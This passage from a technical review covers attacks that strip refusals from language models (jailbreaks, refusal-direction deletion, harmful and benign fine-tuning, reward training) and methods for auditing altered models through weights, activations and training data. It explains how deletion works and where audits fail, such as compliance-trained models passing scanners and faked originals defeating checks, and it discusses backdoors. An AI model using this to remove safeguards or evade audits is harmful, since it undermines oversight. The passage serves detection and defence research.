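The tax, meaning the proportion of its accuracy that a model loses under attack, reached 92% in the worst case. Llama-3.1-70B normally solved 93.9% of school mathematics problems, and a tax of that size would leave it solving fewer than one in ten. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and attacks that got past refusals equally often could have very different taxes. The researchers also tested a more realistic case by rewording mathematics problems to mention harmful topics, so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused them because of its safety training. Some attacks then got answers more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%.

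Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost no less performance than smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that among newer Claude models, stronger models lost less. The average loss over 28 attacks was 33.1% for the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, and 7.7% for the strongest, Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning. The results may conflict because the studies used different attacks. Most attacks in the later study disguised the request in a code, and the weaker models often failed to decode it.

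Changing the weights avoids this problem, because the model receives the request in plain words. Nikolić and colleagues' fine-tuning attack largely preserved accuracy, but it was unusually gentle because it trained the models on correct answers to the kind of question they would later face. Training on harmful answers can reduce accuracy far more. By the same formula, Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuned Llama lost 97% of its accuracy in school mathematics, a larger loss than the worst jailbreak caused in either study. Refusal removal and reward training did not reduce Llama's accuracy.

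## Whether the altered model still recognises harm

A model that has stopped refusing may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but comply anyway. Its refusal rate would be the same in both cases, so researchers have looked for signs of harm recognition in altered models' activations and have asked the models to judge requests, with partly conflicting results.

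### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that chat models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from their tendency to refuse it. The two signals are clearest at different points in the text. Chat software adds the same few tokens, called template tokens, after every user request to mark the start of the model's turn. When Zhao and colleagues left these tokens out, models sometimes answered requests that they otherwise refused.

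They therefore compared the residual stream at the last token of the request and at the last template token, just before the reply. At each point, they took the harmful requests that the model refused as one cluster and the harmless requests that it answered as another, and checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the request's last token, harmful requests the model had answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests it had refused were closer to the harmless one. Just before the reply, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model would refuse them.

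*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges that this is not conclusive. The model may have misclassified the requests it handled wrongly as harmful or harmless, in which case the activations just before the reply could still represent harm, but inaccurately. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires changing the activations and observing what the model does.

### Asking a steered model to judge a request

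The harmfulness direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the request's last token. The refusal direction comes from the template tokens. In Llama-2 the two have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they are nearly at right angles. Adding either one to the residual stream makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions represent different things.

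Zhao and colleagues asked a model whether what a user wanted to do could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No", a word typical of refusals, therefore meant that the model judged the request harmless. When the user wanted to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this answer to "No".

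The bomb result is the most revealing about the refusal direction, because adding that direction pushed the model towards "No", which resembles a refusal but here amounts to calling bomb-making harmless. If the direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. The unchanged answer about the cake is weak evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same, since the refusal direction favours "No" whatever the model's judgement. The best evidence for a separate harm signal is that the harmfulness direction produced "Certainly", which is not a way of refusing.

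In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues said that without the forced choice, a steered model may ignore the question and decline to answer, or may still answer something like "No". They describe the refusal direction as a fairly shallow signal that elicits words of refusal. This could explain why a Gemma model called yoga dangerous when Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction, since a reply that opens with a refusal usually goes on to give a reason, and danger is a common one.

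If the refusal and harmfulness directions are nearly at right angles, removing refusal should leave the model's recognition of harm almost intact. At a cosine similarity of 0.1, deleting the refusal direction leaves about 99.5% of the harmfulness direction's length. The overlap may be larger in other models, and edits that delete several directions may remove more of the harmfulness direction.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that the harmfulness direction varies between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be why training a model to accept one kind of unsafe content can weaken its safety in other areas. The training may act mainly on the refusal signal that all areas share.

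### Harmless fine-tuning of eight models

Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusal, and one proposed explanation is that it erases what the model learned about harm in safety training. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, using 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions usually had this effect, while training on mathematics or medical exam questions usually did not.

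For each original model, the researchers trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, both at the request's last token and just before the reply. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to the fine-tuned versions. This tests whether the original model's way of representing harm still works, whereas a newly trained probe might succeed by finding the information in a new form.

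One measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At the request's last token, AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

Harmful and harmless requests can still be ranked almost perfectly when the gap between their scores shrinks, so Cao and colleagues also measured separation. This is the difference between the two groups' mean scores divided by their typical spread. The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained after fine-tuning.

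| Probe | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal held | Just before reply, refusal weakened | Just before reply, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen harm probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harm probe retrained on each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen harm probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for length of request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

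At the request's last token, the frozen probe separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before. Just before the reply, however, models with weakened refusal kept a median of only 0.38 of the original separation. The gap between the mean scores had fallen to about 0.53 of its original size and the spread had grown by a factor of 1.30, which together would reduce the separation to about 0.41 (0.53 / 1.30). The gap narrowed because the scores for harmful requests moved towards the harmless side while those for harmless requests stayed where they were.

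Across all 138 models, the separation just before the reply fell as harmful compliance rose (a rank correlation of −0.87), but the separation at the request's last token was almost unrelated to compliance (0.16). Individual requests showed the same pattern. They were scored on a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1. Just before the reply, the harmful requests that weakened models answered had a median score of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. At the request's last token, the answered requests still scored 0.95.

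Some of this loss comes from a general disturbance that fine-tuning causes at the token just before the reply, where a probe for whether a request was long or short also became less accurate. But the harm probe tracked refusal much more closely than the length probe did. In all eight models, every version with weakened refusal kept less harm separation than every version whose refusal held. The length probe separated the two groups this cleanly in only two models. Retraining the harm probe recovered part of the loss, which suggests that fine-tuning had rearranged some of the information rather than removed it.

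The results at the request's last token are near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless test requests came from different collections. On requests from sources not used to train the probes, even the original models' AUROC was only 0.83 to 0.96 when the harmless requests were ordinary. In this test, fine-tuned models with weakened refusal kept 0.84 of the separation at the request's last token, a real loss but a much smaller one than just before the reply.

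The order of events is consistent with the change just before the reply causing compliance, but the study does not show that it does. An eighth of the way through training, models that ended up with weakened refusal had already lost half of the separation, while compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. Both changes could have a common cause.

### Harm signals in models without safety training

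Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, applied frozen probes to six models after fine-tuning them on harmful answers. They measured only at the last token before the reply. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, so the probes still usually ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. But in 49 of the 72 cases, the original threshold for calling a request harmful was at most 60% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

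A shift in the scores can leave harmful requests ranked above harmless ones while moving them below the threshold. Suppose that harmful requests used to score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, with a threshold of 5. If every score falls by 4, the ranking is unchanged, but every request is now below the threshold. An auditor would then conclude that the model still recognised harm if they checked only the ranking, but not if they checked only the threshold.

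Lee and colleagues also trained probes on three base models, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained. The probes' AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions of the same models. A simple classifier that used only the words in the requests, without a language model, reached about 0.84. Most of the information that lets a probe identify harmful requests therefore comes from pretraining or from the wording.

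If a model could separate harmful from harmless requests before safety training, finding the same ability with a probe after an attack doesn't show that the attack left intact anything that safety training added. It may show only that the model still represents what a request is about. To recognise harm, the model would also need to use this information when it judges a request or decides how to reply, which a probe can't test.

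### Explicit judgements after three attacks

Asking an altered model to judge requests is a more direct test of whether it can use the information. Kabir and Tiganj did this with their three multiple-choice questions about policy violation, refusal and actionable harm. They used the model's probability for each answer letter instead of the text it wrote, so a model that had trouble formatting its answers could still give a usable judgement.

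After reward training, both models rated the requests much as the originals did, even though they complied with such requests when asked directly. After supervised fine-tuning, both models' ratings fell sharply. Refusal removal left Llama's ratings near the maximum but lowered Qwen's to an intermediate level. Llama's result is expected if harm and refusal have nearly independent directions. Qwen's result suggests that the directions overlap more in that model, or that the edit removed something else.

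However, the test included only harmful requests, so a model that rated everything as dangerous would also have scored well. ToxiGen is a useful check because it tests whether a model can tell hateful statements from harmless ones. Reward training left Qwen's ToxiGen score almost unchanged and lowered Llama's somewhat, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered both much more, to 58.7 for Qwen and 43.2 for Llama.

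A model can recognise a harmful request without accurately predicting how it will respond. Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models about their own behaviour, and the answers were unreliable. The altered Qwen models generally rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests. The original Llama and the versions altered by reward training and refusal removal all described themselves as more likely to comply than a typical safety-trained assistant, so this answer didn't distinguish those versions from the original.

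### Prompting the models to reflect on safety

If a model can still recognise harm but doesn't act on it, a reminder might restore some refusals. Kabir and Tiganj added an instruction to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe, whether a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether an answer would enable harm. They scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Attack | Without reflection | With reflection | Fall |
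|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward training | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward training | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection works on reward-trained models and has a negligible effect on fine-tuned ones. This is reasonable for Qwen, where reflection lowered the reward-trained model's score to the minimum and hardly changed the fine-tuned model's. It is wrong for Llama, where reflection lowered the supervised fine-tuned model's score slightly more than the reward-trained model's. After refusal removal, reflection reduced harmfulness moderately on Qwen and more strongly on Llama.

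The two tests also give conflicting results for the fine-tuned Llama. Its ratings of harmful requests had collapsed, yet a prompt about safety halved the harmfulness of its replies. The model may have kept some ability to recognise harm that the rating questions did not detect. But it had also lost much of its general ability, and the longer, more complicated prompt may have produced more confused replies, which would also score low on harmfulness. Counting how many of the safer replies were clear refusals would help distinguish between these explanations.

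### Comparing internal representations

Behavioural tests depend on a model's ability to follow instructions, so Kabir and Tiganj also compared the altered models' activations with the originals'. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and two standard similarity measures. Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between the activations for every pair of requests in each model, then compares the pattern of distances across the two models. Centred kernel alignment also compares the relationships between requests, and its score doesn't change if all of a model's activations are rotated together.

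By both measures, reward-trained models were the most like the originals and fine-tuned models were the least. The reward-trained models stayed close to the originals in the early layers and diverged mainly in later ones. After refusal removal, Qwen followed a similar pattern but diverged more in the deeper layers, while Llama began to diverge much earlier. Models reward-trained on different categories of harmful request were more similar to one another than to the original. This fits the earlier finding that compliance learned on one topic spreads to others.

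Overall similarity is only indirect evidence about harm recognition, because a model can change a great deal and still distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Cao and colleagues found this in models with refusal weakened by harmless fine-tuning. The activations at the request's last token moved by a median of about half the distance between the harmful and harmless means, but the two kinds of request remained separated. The large change after supervised fine-tuning may also partly reflect the imperfect match between the two kinds of training.

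### Restoring the refusal direction

A more specific test is to put the original refusal signal back and see whether refusals return. Kabir and Tiganj ran the original and altered models on the same request and measured each one's component along the original refusal direction, r. If the original has component a, the altered model has component b, and the altered model's activations are h, the restored activations are

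h' = h + λ(a − b)r

where λ sets the strength of the repair. At λ = 1, the component along r becomes exactly what it was in the original model, and everything at right angles to r stays the same. In the earlier toy example, deletion changed (2, 1, 5) to (0.8, −0.6, 5), which reduced the component along r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from 2 to 0. Adding back 2r gives (2, 1, 5) again.

The repair worked well after refusal removal, partly worked after reward training and did essentially nothing after supervised fine-tuning. The order was the same on Qwen and Llama. The success after refusal removal is close to what would be expected from the arithmetic, since the repair reverses the edit, but it also suggests that the edit left the later layers able to turn the signal into a refusal.

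Reward training preserved much more of the original difference between harmful and harmless requests along r than supervised fine-tuning did. Since there was less of this signal to restore, the partial success of restoring it suggests that a learned tendency to comply was outweighing the signal that remained. Supervised fine-tuning removed much of the signal, but restoring it made no difference. The later layers may no longer have turned it into a refusal, or the learned tendency to answer may have been too strong.

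This test examines how the attacks work. It would be impractical as a repair because it needs the original model's activations for every request. Kabir and Tiganj also searched for the layer and strength that worked best on each model. They caution that neither this test nor the similarity measures alone can show whether an attack preserved or destroyed a model's representations of safety.

### Why studies of harmful fine-tuning disagree

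In Leong and colleagues' experiment on Llama-2-7B, training on harmful answers damaged the harm signal in the upper layers. But Zhao and colleagues report that training models to accept harmful requests had minimal effect on the harm signal. Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, so the difference between reward training and imitation can't explain the conflict.

The two studies' results probably differ partly because they measured the harmfulness signal at different tokens. Leong and colleagues applied probes from the original model at the last token of the whole input, just before the reply. Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness at the last token of the request. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken the signal before the reply but leave it intact at the request in the same model. If harmful fine-tuning works similarly, Leong and colleagues measured damage to the refusal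 signal more than damage to the model's recognition of harm.

Leong and colleagues found that after a model was trained on harmful answers, their probes still worked well from about the 14th layer and became much less accurate only beyond the 19th. Information about harm therefore reached the last token and weakened only in later layers. They describe this as a disruption in how the upper layers transmit the signal, and suggest using the middle layers to detect harmful requests even in attacked models. The finding is compatible with a model that recognises harm early on and then fails to act on it.

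The results for the model trained to adopt an obedient identity are harder to explain. It complied about as readily as the model trained on harmful answers, yet the probes at its last token worked almost as well as in the original. If that token only reflected whether a model would refuse, its signal should have weakened too. The choice of measure may explain this, because Leong and colleagues used AUROC and another measure of classification accuracy, neither of which necessarily changes when two well-separated groups move closer together. In Cao and colleagues' models, AUROC just before the reply stayed at or above 0.981 even where most of the separation was gone. The groups in the obedient model may also have moved closer together without overlapping much.

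Leong and colleagues found that training on harmful answers shifted the activations for harmful requests much further than those for harmless ones, while training in an obedient identity shifted both about equally. Training in the obedient identity may therefore have changed how the model responds to requests in general, without specifically changing how it represents harmful ones.

The collapse of explicit judgements in Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuned models needs a separate explanation, because it was measured from the models' answers rather than by a probe. A badly degraded model's answers may not reflect information that its activations still contain. Using answer-letter probabilities avoids formatting problems, but the model must still interpret the question and match each letter to a rating. The fine-tuned Llama probably did this poorly, since it had also become much worse at an easy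 multiple-choice science test.

This explanation is less convincing for the fine-tuned Qwen. Its score on the same science test rose slightly, from 55.4 to 58.5, yet its judgements of harm also collapsed. It followed far fewer instructions than before, and the rating prompt contained the harmful request, so the model may have responded to the request more than to the question about it. It may also have lost some of its ability to judge harm. To find out, researchers could apply a frozen probe at the request's last token and ask the same model to rate requests on a neutral quality, such as how technical they are. If the probe still worked but the model gave poor ratings on both questions, that would suggest that it still recognises harm but fails to report it.

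Overall, the evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers usually leaves information about harm in the activations for the request but disrupts the model's later use of it. On this view, how much a model can still say about harm depends on how much general damage the training did. For reward training, the evidence that recognition survives comes mainly from explicit judgements by two small models, because the studies led by Cao, Lee and Leong all examined supervised fine-tuning.

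### Retraining altered models to refuse

If a model still represents harm, further safety training might only need to reconnect that information to refusal. But repairing models this way has proved difficult. Reversing the rewards hardly changed the Llama model that Liu and colleagues had attacked, and when Gong and colleagues trained another Llama model on safe answers, it became less safe.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied repair more systematically in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They used four kinds of supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of preference training to undo the safety training of four models, then tested the same methods for restoring it. Different methods worked best for attack and repair. Direct preference optimisation, one of the two kinds of preference training, restored safety best but made the models less useful. Some effects of earlier training persisted through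 repeated rounds of attack and repair.

Results for individual models show that repair can be unreliable. In one set of tests in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, the four supervised methods lowered Llama 3.1's unsafety score by no more than 0.20 after attacks that used three of those same methods. Direct preference optimisation usually did better, but not after two of the attacks. In one case, repairing Llama 3.1 with a low-rank edit lowered its average usefulness score from 77.52 to 55.78. Another method left its usefulness almost unchanged but did little to restore safety. Gemma 2 stayed about as useful as before, but most methods had little effect on its safety unless the attack had used one particular kind of preference training.

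These results don't show that the models could no longer recognise harm. Training on safe answers rewards the right output whether or not the model bases it on the surviving harm signal, and the training may also change other behaviour. The results also don't show how well retraining works after refusal removal, because all of Zhang and colleagues' attacks were forms of fine-tuning.

*HARC* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to connect its harmfulness and refusal directions so that they work together, both in the prompt and during the response. The paper reports better safety without a loss of general ability. The method is designed to resist jailbreaks, which, according to the paper, suppress both directions before the reply begins. An attacker with access to the weights could try to undo the connection with further training, and resistance to jailbreaks is not evidence that it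 would survive such an attack.

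## How each kind of change can be detected

An altered model usually has the same format and size as the original, and it may answer ordinary questions in almost the same words. An auditor, such as a site that hosts models or a company about to use one, can check for weakened refusals by examining the model's replies, activations or weights. If the auditor also runs the service that did the training, it can examine the training data.

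| Evidence | What the auditor needs | Trusted original |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to harmful requests | A way to send the model prompts | Not needed |
| Activations against a fixed threshold | The weights, and hardware to run the model | Not needed |
| Activations against the original's | The same, plus measurements from the original | Needed |
| Weights | The files of both models, without running either | Needed for reliable results |
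| Training data and both models | Control of the training service | Needed, but the provider already has it |

The trusted original is the model as its developer released it. To use it, the auditor has to know which model the attacker altered and obtain a genuine copy.

### What replies reveal

Testing a model's replies measures the outcome that matters most, but it is slow. Messenger estimates that a full run of HarmBench takes 30 to 60 minutes and more than 1,000 prompts, compared with 10 to 40 seconds and 96 prompts for a scan of activations. A test also detects changes only in the kinds of harm it covers. The edited Kimi K2 that Hadetskyi and colleagues studied had stopped refusing most of their cybersecurity requests but not those about violence, so a test about violence alone would have missed most of the change.

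An auditor also cannot tell from compliance rates alone why a model complies or whether someone has altered it. Messenger sent 20 harmful requests to each of 14 models. Two models with refusal removed complied 93% and 100% of the time, but an unaltered Mistral model complied 95% of the time, and two base Llama models, which never had safety training, complied 75% and 88% of the time.

### The mark that a deleted direction leaves in the weights

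With both sets of weights, an auditor can subtract the original matrix W from the altered matrix W'. Refusal removal replaces W with (I − r rᵀ)W, so the difference is

ΔW = W' − W = −r(rᵀW)

Here rᵀW is a row with one number for each column of W, so every column of ΔW is a multiple of r, and ΔW has rank one. For example, suppose W has the columns (2, 1, 5) and (1, 3, 4), and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) as before. The columns have components of 2 and 3 along r, so the edit subtracts (1.2, 1.6, 0) from the first and (1.8, 2.4, 0) from the second.

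Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces whose sizes are its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries, which is its energy. The largest piece has the share

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

In the example, ΔW consists of one piece with σ₁² = 2² + 3² = 13. The squares of its entries also add up to 13, so E₁ = 1. E₁ is still 1 if the attacker deletes a different direction in each layer, because the auditor calculates it separately for each matrix. If the attacker deletes four directions from the same matrix, ΔW has rank at most four, so E₁ is at least 1/4.

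Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning restricts the change in a matrix to one direction. If fine-tuning made a rank-16 edit with equal singular values to each matrix, E₁ would be 1/16, or about 0.06. An auditor might hope to read a value near 1 as refusal removal and a value near 0.06 as training.

### Why a concentrated change does not reveal its purpose

Real singular values are seldom equal. If each were half the previous one, E₁ would be about 0.75 even for an edit of rank 16. Hurtado (2026) found in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* that real fine-tunes concentrate their energy this way. A cut-off of E₁ = 0.5 wrongly flagged 22% of 37 harmless models, most of them ordinary fine-tunes and merges. In six Qwen models whose fine-tuning could change every weight, E₁ stayed high even as the models lost their refusals.

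Reward training can produce the same value as deletion. The one-direction edits that Thinking Machines trained with rewards have E₁ = 1 by definition.

A high E₁ shows that somebody made a concentrated edit, which may have removed refusals, added them or done something unrelated. The clearest example of an edit that added refusals is a model Hurtado examined. Somebody had removed the model's refusals and then restored them with a training method designed to resist refusal removal. The restored model refused every harmful request in the test, compared with 12% for a version without that training, yet its E₁ was 1.0.

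An auditor can learn more about the purpose of a change by checking which inputs activate the changed directions. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) developed this method in *Watch the Weights* and used it to identify what developers had emphasised in fine-tuning, including mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator. They also tested it on models with a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Some of these models had acquired the backdoor through reward training. The method flagged 93% to 100% of prompts containing the phrase and under 1% of ordinary prompts. A model given ordinary compliance training needs no secret phrase to comply with harmful requests, so these detection rates may not apply to it.

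### Four signatures in the activations

Messenger's scanner looks for altered models by measuring how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie in a model's activations. It uses 16 pairs of similarly worded requests for each of three safety concepts. For each concept, it computes the mean-difference direction and the separation along it, which is the distance between the two groups' means divided by their typical spread. In the earlier toy example, the harmful and harmless means lie at 6.4 and 1.4 along r, so a spread of 1 would give a separation of 5. The scanner passes a model if the separation is above 3.5 and treats a value below 2 as a sign that safety training is missing. If a trusted original is available, the scanner also checks whether the direction still points the same way, requiring a cosine similarity above 0.8.

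The 14 models showed four signatures. The table gives examples, using the separation for harmful content.

| Kind of model | Example | Separation | Similarity to original direction | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | Llama-3.1-8B base model | 0.69 | No original to compare | 75% |
| Refusal removal, groups closer and direction rotated | Edited Llama-3.1-8B | 3.33 (original 5.67) | 0.45 on average | 93% |
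| Refusal removal, direction rotated only | Edited Gemma-2-9B | 4.54 (original 4.66) | 0.84 on average | 100% |
| Compliance training, neither changed much | DarkIdol, from Llama-3.1-8B | 5.45 (original 5.67) | Largely unchanged | 97% |

Two "Dolphin" models, trained to comply on data with the refusals filtered out, had the same low separation as the base models, probably because they never acquired the structure that the scanner looks for. The scanner can therefore find some models trained to comply, but it does so by detecting the absence of earlier safety training.

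The edited Gemma model passes the threshold, and its separation is almost the same as the original's in every layer Messenger checked. Its publisher had found that the usual weight edit worked poorly because Gemma rescales each update before adding it to the residual stream, so it used a different procedure. The change shows up only in a comparison with the original, where similarity is below the scanner's limit of 0.8 in most layers. The rotation is still mild, with similarity averaging 0.84 and never falling below 0.70, compared with a low of 0.30 in the edited Llama.

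The failure to detect DarkIdol matters most for comparing the two attacks. DarkIdol complied with nearly everything, but neither check detected it, because its separation stayed above 4 in every layer from 20% to 90% of the way through the model and its direction was largely intact. Its training procedure is not public. Messenger suggests that the training may have mainly changed the last layers, or the choice of output words, and left the middle of the model unchanged.

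Another possible reason is the token at which the scanner measures. Messenger records activations at the final token of the prompt. If this is the end of the request itself, DarkIdol's result would be expected from Cao and colleagues' work, because the separation in their models shrank only immediately before the reply. A scanner that measured there might do better on such models.

To estimate how well the thresholds generalise, Messenger set them using 13 models, classified the remaining one, and repeated this for all 14. The scanner classified 10 correctly, or 71%. It missed the edited Gemma and DarkIdol. The other two errors were less serious, because the scanner put the edited Llama and the unaltered Mistral that complied 95% of the time in more severe categories than their labels, which was reasonable given how both models behaved.

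The individual scores are also imprecise. Messenger recalculated them on random resamples of the 16 pairs, and 62% of the 95% confidence intervals included the threshold of 3.5. The scores tend to be too high as well, because the scanner scores each model on the same pairs it used to pick the layer and direction that best separate them. One small Llama model scored 8.37, above its confidence interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Across the 14 models, those with larger separation tended to comply less, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.55).

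### Combining activations and weights

Hurtado combined the weight signal E₁ with a different measure of activations. It takes the distance between the harmful and harmless means along the original model's refusal direction, averaged over the middle layers, and divides the altered model's distance by the original's:

ρ = gap in the altered model / gap in the original

A ρ near 1 suggests that the refusal signal is intact. In the toy example, the original gap is 6.4 − 1.4 = 5, and deleting r makes both means zero, so ρ = 0. Hurtado combined the measures by putting −ρ and E₁ on a common scale and adding them.

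The test included 57 modified models that no longer refused and 37 harmless ones. They came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and a group of Qwen models trained on the output of a DeepSeek model. In the table, AUROC measures how well modified models are ranked above harmless ones, and the other columns depend on a chosen cut-off.

| Signal | AUROC | Modified models caught | Harmless models flagged |
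|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (ρ) | 0.84 | 63% | 14% |
| Weights (E₁) | 0.90 | 90% | 22% |
| Combined | 0.95 | 93% | 14% |

The combined test missed 4 of the 57 modified models and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 harmless ones. When Hurtado set the cut-off without using any models from the family under test, the test caught 90% of the modified models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. The samples were small, so these rates could be several points higher or lower in a larger one.

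ρ and E₁ are useful together because they fail on different models. ρ may miss an edit that deletes several directions, because part of the gap along the original direction may remain. It may also miss edits to models that reason at length before answering, because the decision to refuse may form during the reasoning, after the point where ρ is measured. In both cases, the change to the weights can still be concentrated enough for E₁ to detect. But E₁ can also be high for edits that have no effect on refusal. When Hurtado deleted a direction at right angles to the refusal direction, E₁ was 1.0, but ρ stayed at 0.99 and the model still refused.

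The sample consists mainly of refusal removals, so the 0.95 is much weaker evidence for detecting compliance training. Models like DarkIdol could keep a normal ρ, and training that spreads its changes over many directions would give a low E₁. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that less extreme cases would also be hard to classify. On a similar but not identical measure, their models with weakened refusal still had about 0.53 of the original gap just before the reply. Hurtado's cut-off for activations alone was 0.5, so a typical model of that kind would narrowly pass.

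The true false-alarm rate may also be higher than reported, because none of the 37 harmless models had extra training to strengthen refusal. A false original, or training aimed at the audit's measures, can defeat the audit altogether. Hurtado therefore recommends relying only on originals that the publisher has signed, and treating a flag as a reason for a person to look more closely.

### Marks specific to deletion

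The formula for ΔW has two further consequences that can separate deletion from other concentrated edits. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleave*, built an audit on them. If the attacker deletes one direction from several matrices in a layer, all of those matrices change along the same direction. The change also cancels something that was already there, since

rᵀΔW = −rᵀW

In the example, W has components (2, 3) along r and ΔW has components (−2, −3), which point in exactly opposite directions. The change from fine-tuning isn't determined by what the matrix already contained along r, so the two rows are usually nearly unrelated. This test could therefore distinguish deletion from reward training confined to one direction, even though E₁ is 1 for both.

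Some tools restore the original size of the weights after the edit. This spreads the change over many directions, which is why one edited Llama model had an E₁ of only 0.014. Deletion can still be detected in such models because it makes rᵀW' = 0, so the matrix can no longer produce output along r and its smallest singular value drops to zero. Multiplying the rows by non-zero factors does not change the matrix's rank, so this value stays at zero.

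Huang and colleagues tested the audit on 44 public models, 23 with refusal removed and 21 with harmless changes. With a cut-off high enough to avoid false alarms, E₁ alone detected 17 of the 23. The audit that combined all the marks detected all 23, also without false alarms. Of these, 22 scored at least 0.88, and the other, which had been edited along several directions that differed between matrices, scored 0.09. No model with harmless changes scored above 0.03.

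The harmless models in this study had an E₁ of at most about 0.43, so Hurtado's cut-off of 0.5 would have flagged none of them. Hurtado's false-alarm rate of 22% evidently depends on which harmless models are tested.

The perfect score applies only to detecting deleted directions. The study included no models trained to comply with harmful requests, and such training would not be expected to leave the marks the audit checks for. A model trained this way can therefore pass the audit and still comply with every harmful request. A positive result also does not prove that the edit targeted refusal, because deleting any other direction would leave the same marks. The auditor would still have to check activations or replies to find out what the edit removed.

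### Auditing without a trusted original

Auditors often lack a reliable original, for instance when a model merges several others or its uploader does not say where it came from. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can confirm that the file is identical to the publisher's. But compressing a model or converting its format also changes the checksum, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum supplied with a malicious model shows nothing about how the model behaves.

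Weight tests do much worse without the original model to compare against. When Huang and colleagues looked for very small singular values without that comparison, they got false alarms on 17 of 21 harmless models, evidently because some matrices have small singular values to begin with. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method on the fine-tuned weights alone, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others.

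Tanveer tested a backdoor scanner that can work without the original model for comparison. It correctly labelled four of five altered models as backdoored, but labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 unaltered models. Such a scanner may help an investigator who already has reason to examine a model, but it cannot show that a model is safe to use.

Activation tests depend less on having the original model, though they also benefit from it. In Hurtado's comparison on unfamiliar model families, Messenger's fixed thresholds detected 35% of modified models and ρ detected 83%. These rates are not directly comparable, because the thresholds wrongly flagged 6% of harmless models and ρ wrongly flagged 27%.

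A trained detector might eventually recognise altered weights by itself. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes a neural network that takes another model's weights as input and predicts whether that model has been fine-tuned and which weights changed. It halved the error of earlier networks of this type at locating the changed weights, but only in small, controlled experiments. Knowing which weights changed would also not show what the fine-tuning was for.

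### When the provider hosts the training

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. These customers can't delete the refusal direction, so the provider has to look for compliance training. The provider is better placed to do this than other auditors because it has the original model, the altered model and the training data.

Screening each training example for harmful content can miss an attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assembled eight attacks that pass such screening. In some, each example is harmless by itself, but the examples together teach a harmful pattern. In others, the harmful text is in code or makes up a very small part of the data. Testing the resulting model with ordinary harmful requests can also miss an attack, because some of the models comply only when a request has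 the form they learned in training.

Egler and colleagues gave the task to an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It could read the training data, question both models and run tests, and it ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of the eight attacked models and on five harmless fine-tunes. The table gives the percentage of audits of attacked models that the agent flagged when the score cut-off allowed false alarms in at most 1% or 5% of the audits of harmless fine-tunes.

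| What the agent could use | At most 1% false alarms | At most 5% false alarms |
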